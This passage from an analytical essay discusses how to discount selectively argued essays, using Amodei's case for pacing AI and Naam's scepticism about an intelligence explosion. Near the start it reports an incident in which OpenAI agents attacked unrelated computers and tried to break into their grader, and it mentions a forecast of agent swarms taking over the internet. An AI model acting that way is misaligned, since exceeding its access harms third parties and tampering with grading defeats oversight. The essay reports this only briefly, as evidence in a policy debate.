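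Amodei's best evidence is the incident he gives as his second reason for changing his mind, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. This evidence is easier to check because METR, which belongs to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, investigated the incident and published a report. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is harder to assess because he gives no probability or calculation.

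Amodei raises two reasons people might dismiss the incident, that it did little damage and that it was one company's failure, and answers each immediately. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* found a harder objection to his plan. Limiting how fast AI may improve itself requires a way to measure that speed from outside, and a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. According to the column, Amodei concedes that companies could get around limits on what goes into training, but doesn't concede that nobody has built the measuring tool his plan needs.

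In his opening pages, Amodei presents Anthropic as a company that has tried to put "prudence over profit". He doesn't mention there that it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Many readers will already know this, but it belongs in the essay because Amodei would gain or lose a great deal of money from the policy he recommends.

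Amodei's proposal could improve the answer to the fifth question. He wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic has committed to this. How much the public learns will depend on the evaluators' contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who say that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

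In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei also gives his reasons for opposing a complete halt to AI development, including his belief that people can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This sounds like a stronger commitment than anything in the September essay's opening, but he names no observation that would trigger it, and only Anthropic would know whether its beliefs had changed.

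After both September essays were published, METR, an outside group, reported on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which supports Amodei's account against Naam's in the factual dispute. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, warns that the report uses Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that the public can't see. Most readers therefore have to trust METR's assessment.

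Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report, many people began to expect powerful AI sooner. He asks why they needed METR to tell them what the AI companies had been saying for months. One answer is that they had discounted the companies' statements because the companies had a motive to exaggerate. That was reasonable, but readers who had given the statements no weight had to revise their forecasts the most.

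### How far to discount Naam's essay

Noah Smith, who publishes the blog Noahpinion and hosted Naam's essay, has listed its basic arguments, so a reader can try the pool model on it. The claim is that AI improving itself won't soon lead to a runaway explosion of intelligence. Smith counts four arguments for it:

- AI can automate only short pieces of AI research.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds it up less.
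- Diminishing returns also mean that faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of speeding up yet.

The essay also contains at least two points against the claim: forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks.

Suppose a reader starts at 50% and, as in the pool model, treats each argument as 1.5 times as likely to support the right side as the wrong one. The four arguments alone would move her to 84%. If she also counted the two considerations against, she would be at 69%.

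Naam's pool must have held at least these six. The upper limit is a guess, but he has had a long time to collect arguments. In 2014 he wrote two sceptical guest posts for another blog, one of them titled "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears". Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, wrote a friendly reply. Naam has since published a further post arguing that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. Other writers have added arguments too. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to brilliant in a few years. Someone who has followed the subject for 12 years could easily know 20 arguments, so a pool of between six and 21 seems plausible.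 (An odd number at the top avoids ties.)

Naam might have written a sceptical essay regardless of what he found, or he might have argued for whichever side had more arguments. In either case, we assume that he presents four arguments for his side and two against it whenever he has found enough of each.

| Selection rule | Pool of 6 | Pool of 11 | Pool of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues this side whatever he finds | 69% | 57% | 50% |
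| Argues for whichever side has more | 69% | 75% | 83% |

The correct belief could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 83%. Information from outside the essay narrows the range a little. Smith says he talked Naam into writing the essay after a long private debate, so Smith knew which side Naam would take. Together with the posts from 2014, this suggests the first row, with a range of 50% to 69%. But Naam may also have kept testing his view over the 12 years he has held it, and might have dropped it if the evidence had turned against it. He says that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI and that he is open to breakthroughs that would change his view. An advocate could write that too, so it doesn't settle which row applies.

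Reading the essay more closely won't narrow the range much, because the missing facts are about what Naam did before he wrote it. The range widens under other assumptions. The second and third arguments both depend on diminishing returns, and if they count as one, the 69% for a pool of six falls to 60%. The arguments may also be stronger than the model assumes. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and if that is right, this argument alone should move a reader from 50% to well above 60%. If every argument were three times as likely to turn up on the right side, instead of one and a half times, the table would run from 55% to 99%. Stronger arguments make the discount more uncertain because it matters more whether the author would have found them anyway.

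METR's later report contradicts the fourth argument, so a reader today should consider it when forming her own belief. But she shouldn't fault Naam for leaving it out, because it didn't exist when he wrote.

He could have narrowed the range with one sentence saying that he found ten arguments for his view and eight against. The model would then give 69% whichever rule he followed. The reader would still have to decide how strong the arguments were, but she could do that by reading them.

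### Suspicion as an excuse

Even under the harshest assumptions in the table, a reader of Naam's essay stays at 50%, where she started. That may tempt her to ignore the essay if she dislikes its conclusion, but it gives her no reason to become more confident that an explosion is coming. She would have a reason if his best arguments were weaker than she'd expect from someone with so many to choose from, but she would have to read and assess them to find out.

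Selection also doesn't change whether a particular statement is true. OpenAI's models succeeded on 86% of the short tasks no matter who quotes the figure. A reader who suspects that Naam picked it to make AI look weak will learn more from looking up the results for longer tasks in OpenAI's report than from wondering about his motives.

Motives are particularly easy to misuse because they can explain almost anything. When the head of an AI company asks for limits on AI, one critic can say that he is advertising his product's power, and another that he wants rules to protect his lead. If he had said that AI was safe, both could have accused him of protecting his sales. The New Indian Express column reports that Donald Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The column answers with the economist George Stigler's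 theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Trump's question and Stigler's theory both concern why Amodei might want the rules, not whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Karpf shows how to judge an argument separately from its author's interests. He begins by agreeing with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but he also lists Anthropic's commercial interests in detail and thinks it would be a mistake to let Amodei's industry regulate itself.

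A reader can check whether she is being fair by working out the discount for two authors, one she agrees with and one she doesn't. If she assumes that Naam knew 21 arguments and would have written the same essay regardless, she needs a reason not to assume this of Amodei, who has worked on AI for 12 years and can draw on a company's research staff. She should also write down both discounts before she looks at how they change her estimate. If she takes 30 points off every opponent and five off every ally when their disclosures are no different, she is selecting arguments by whether she agrees with the author.
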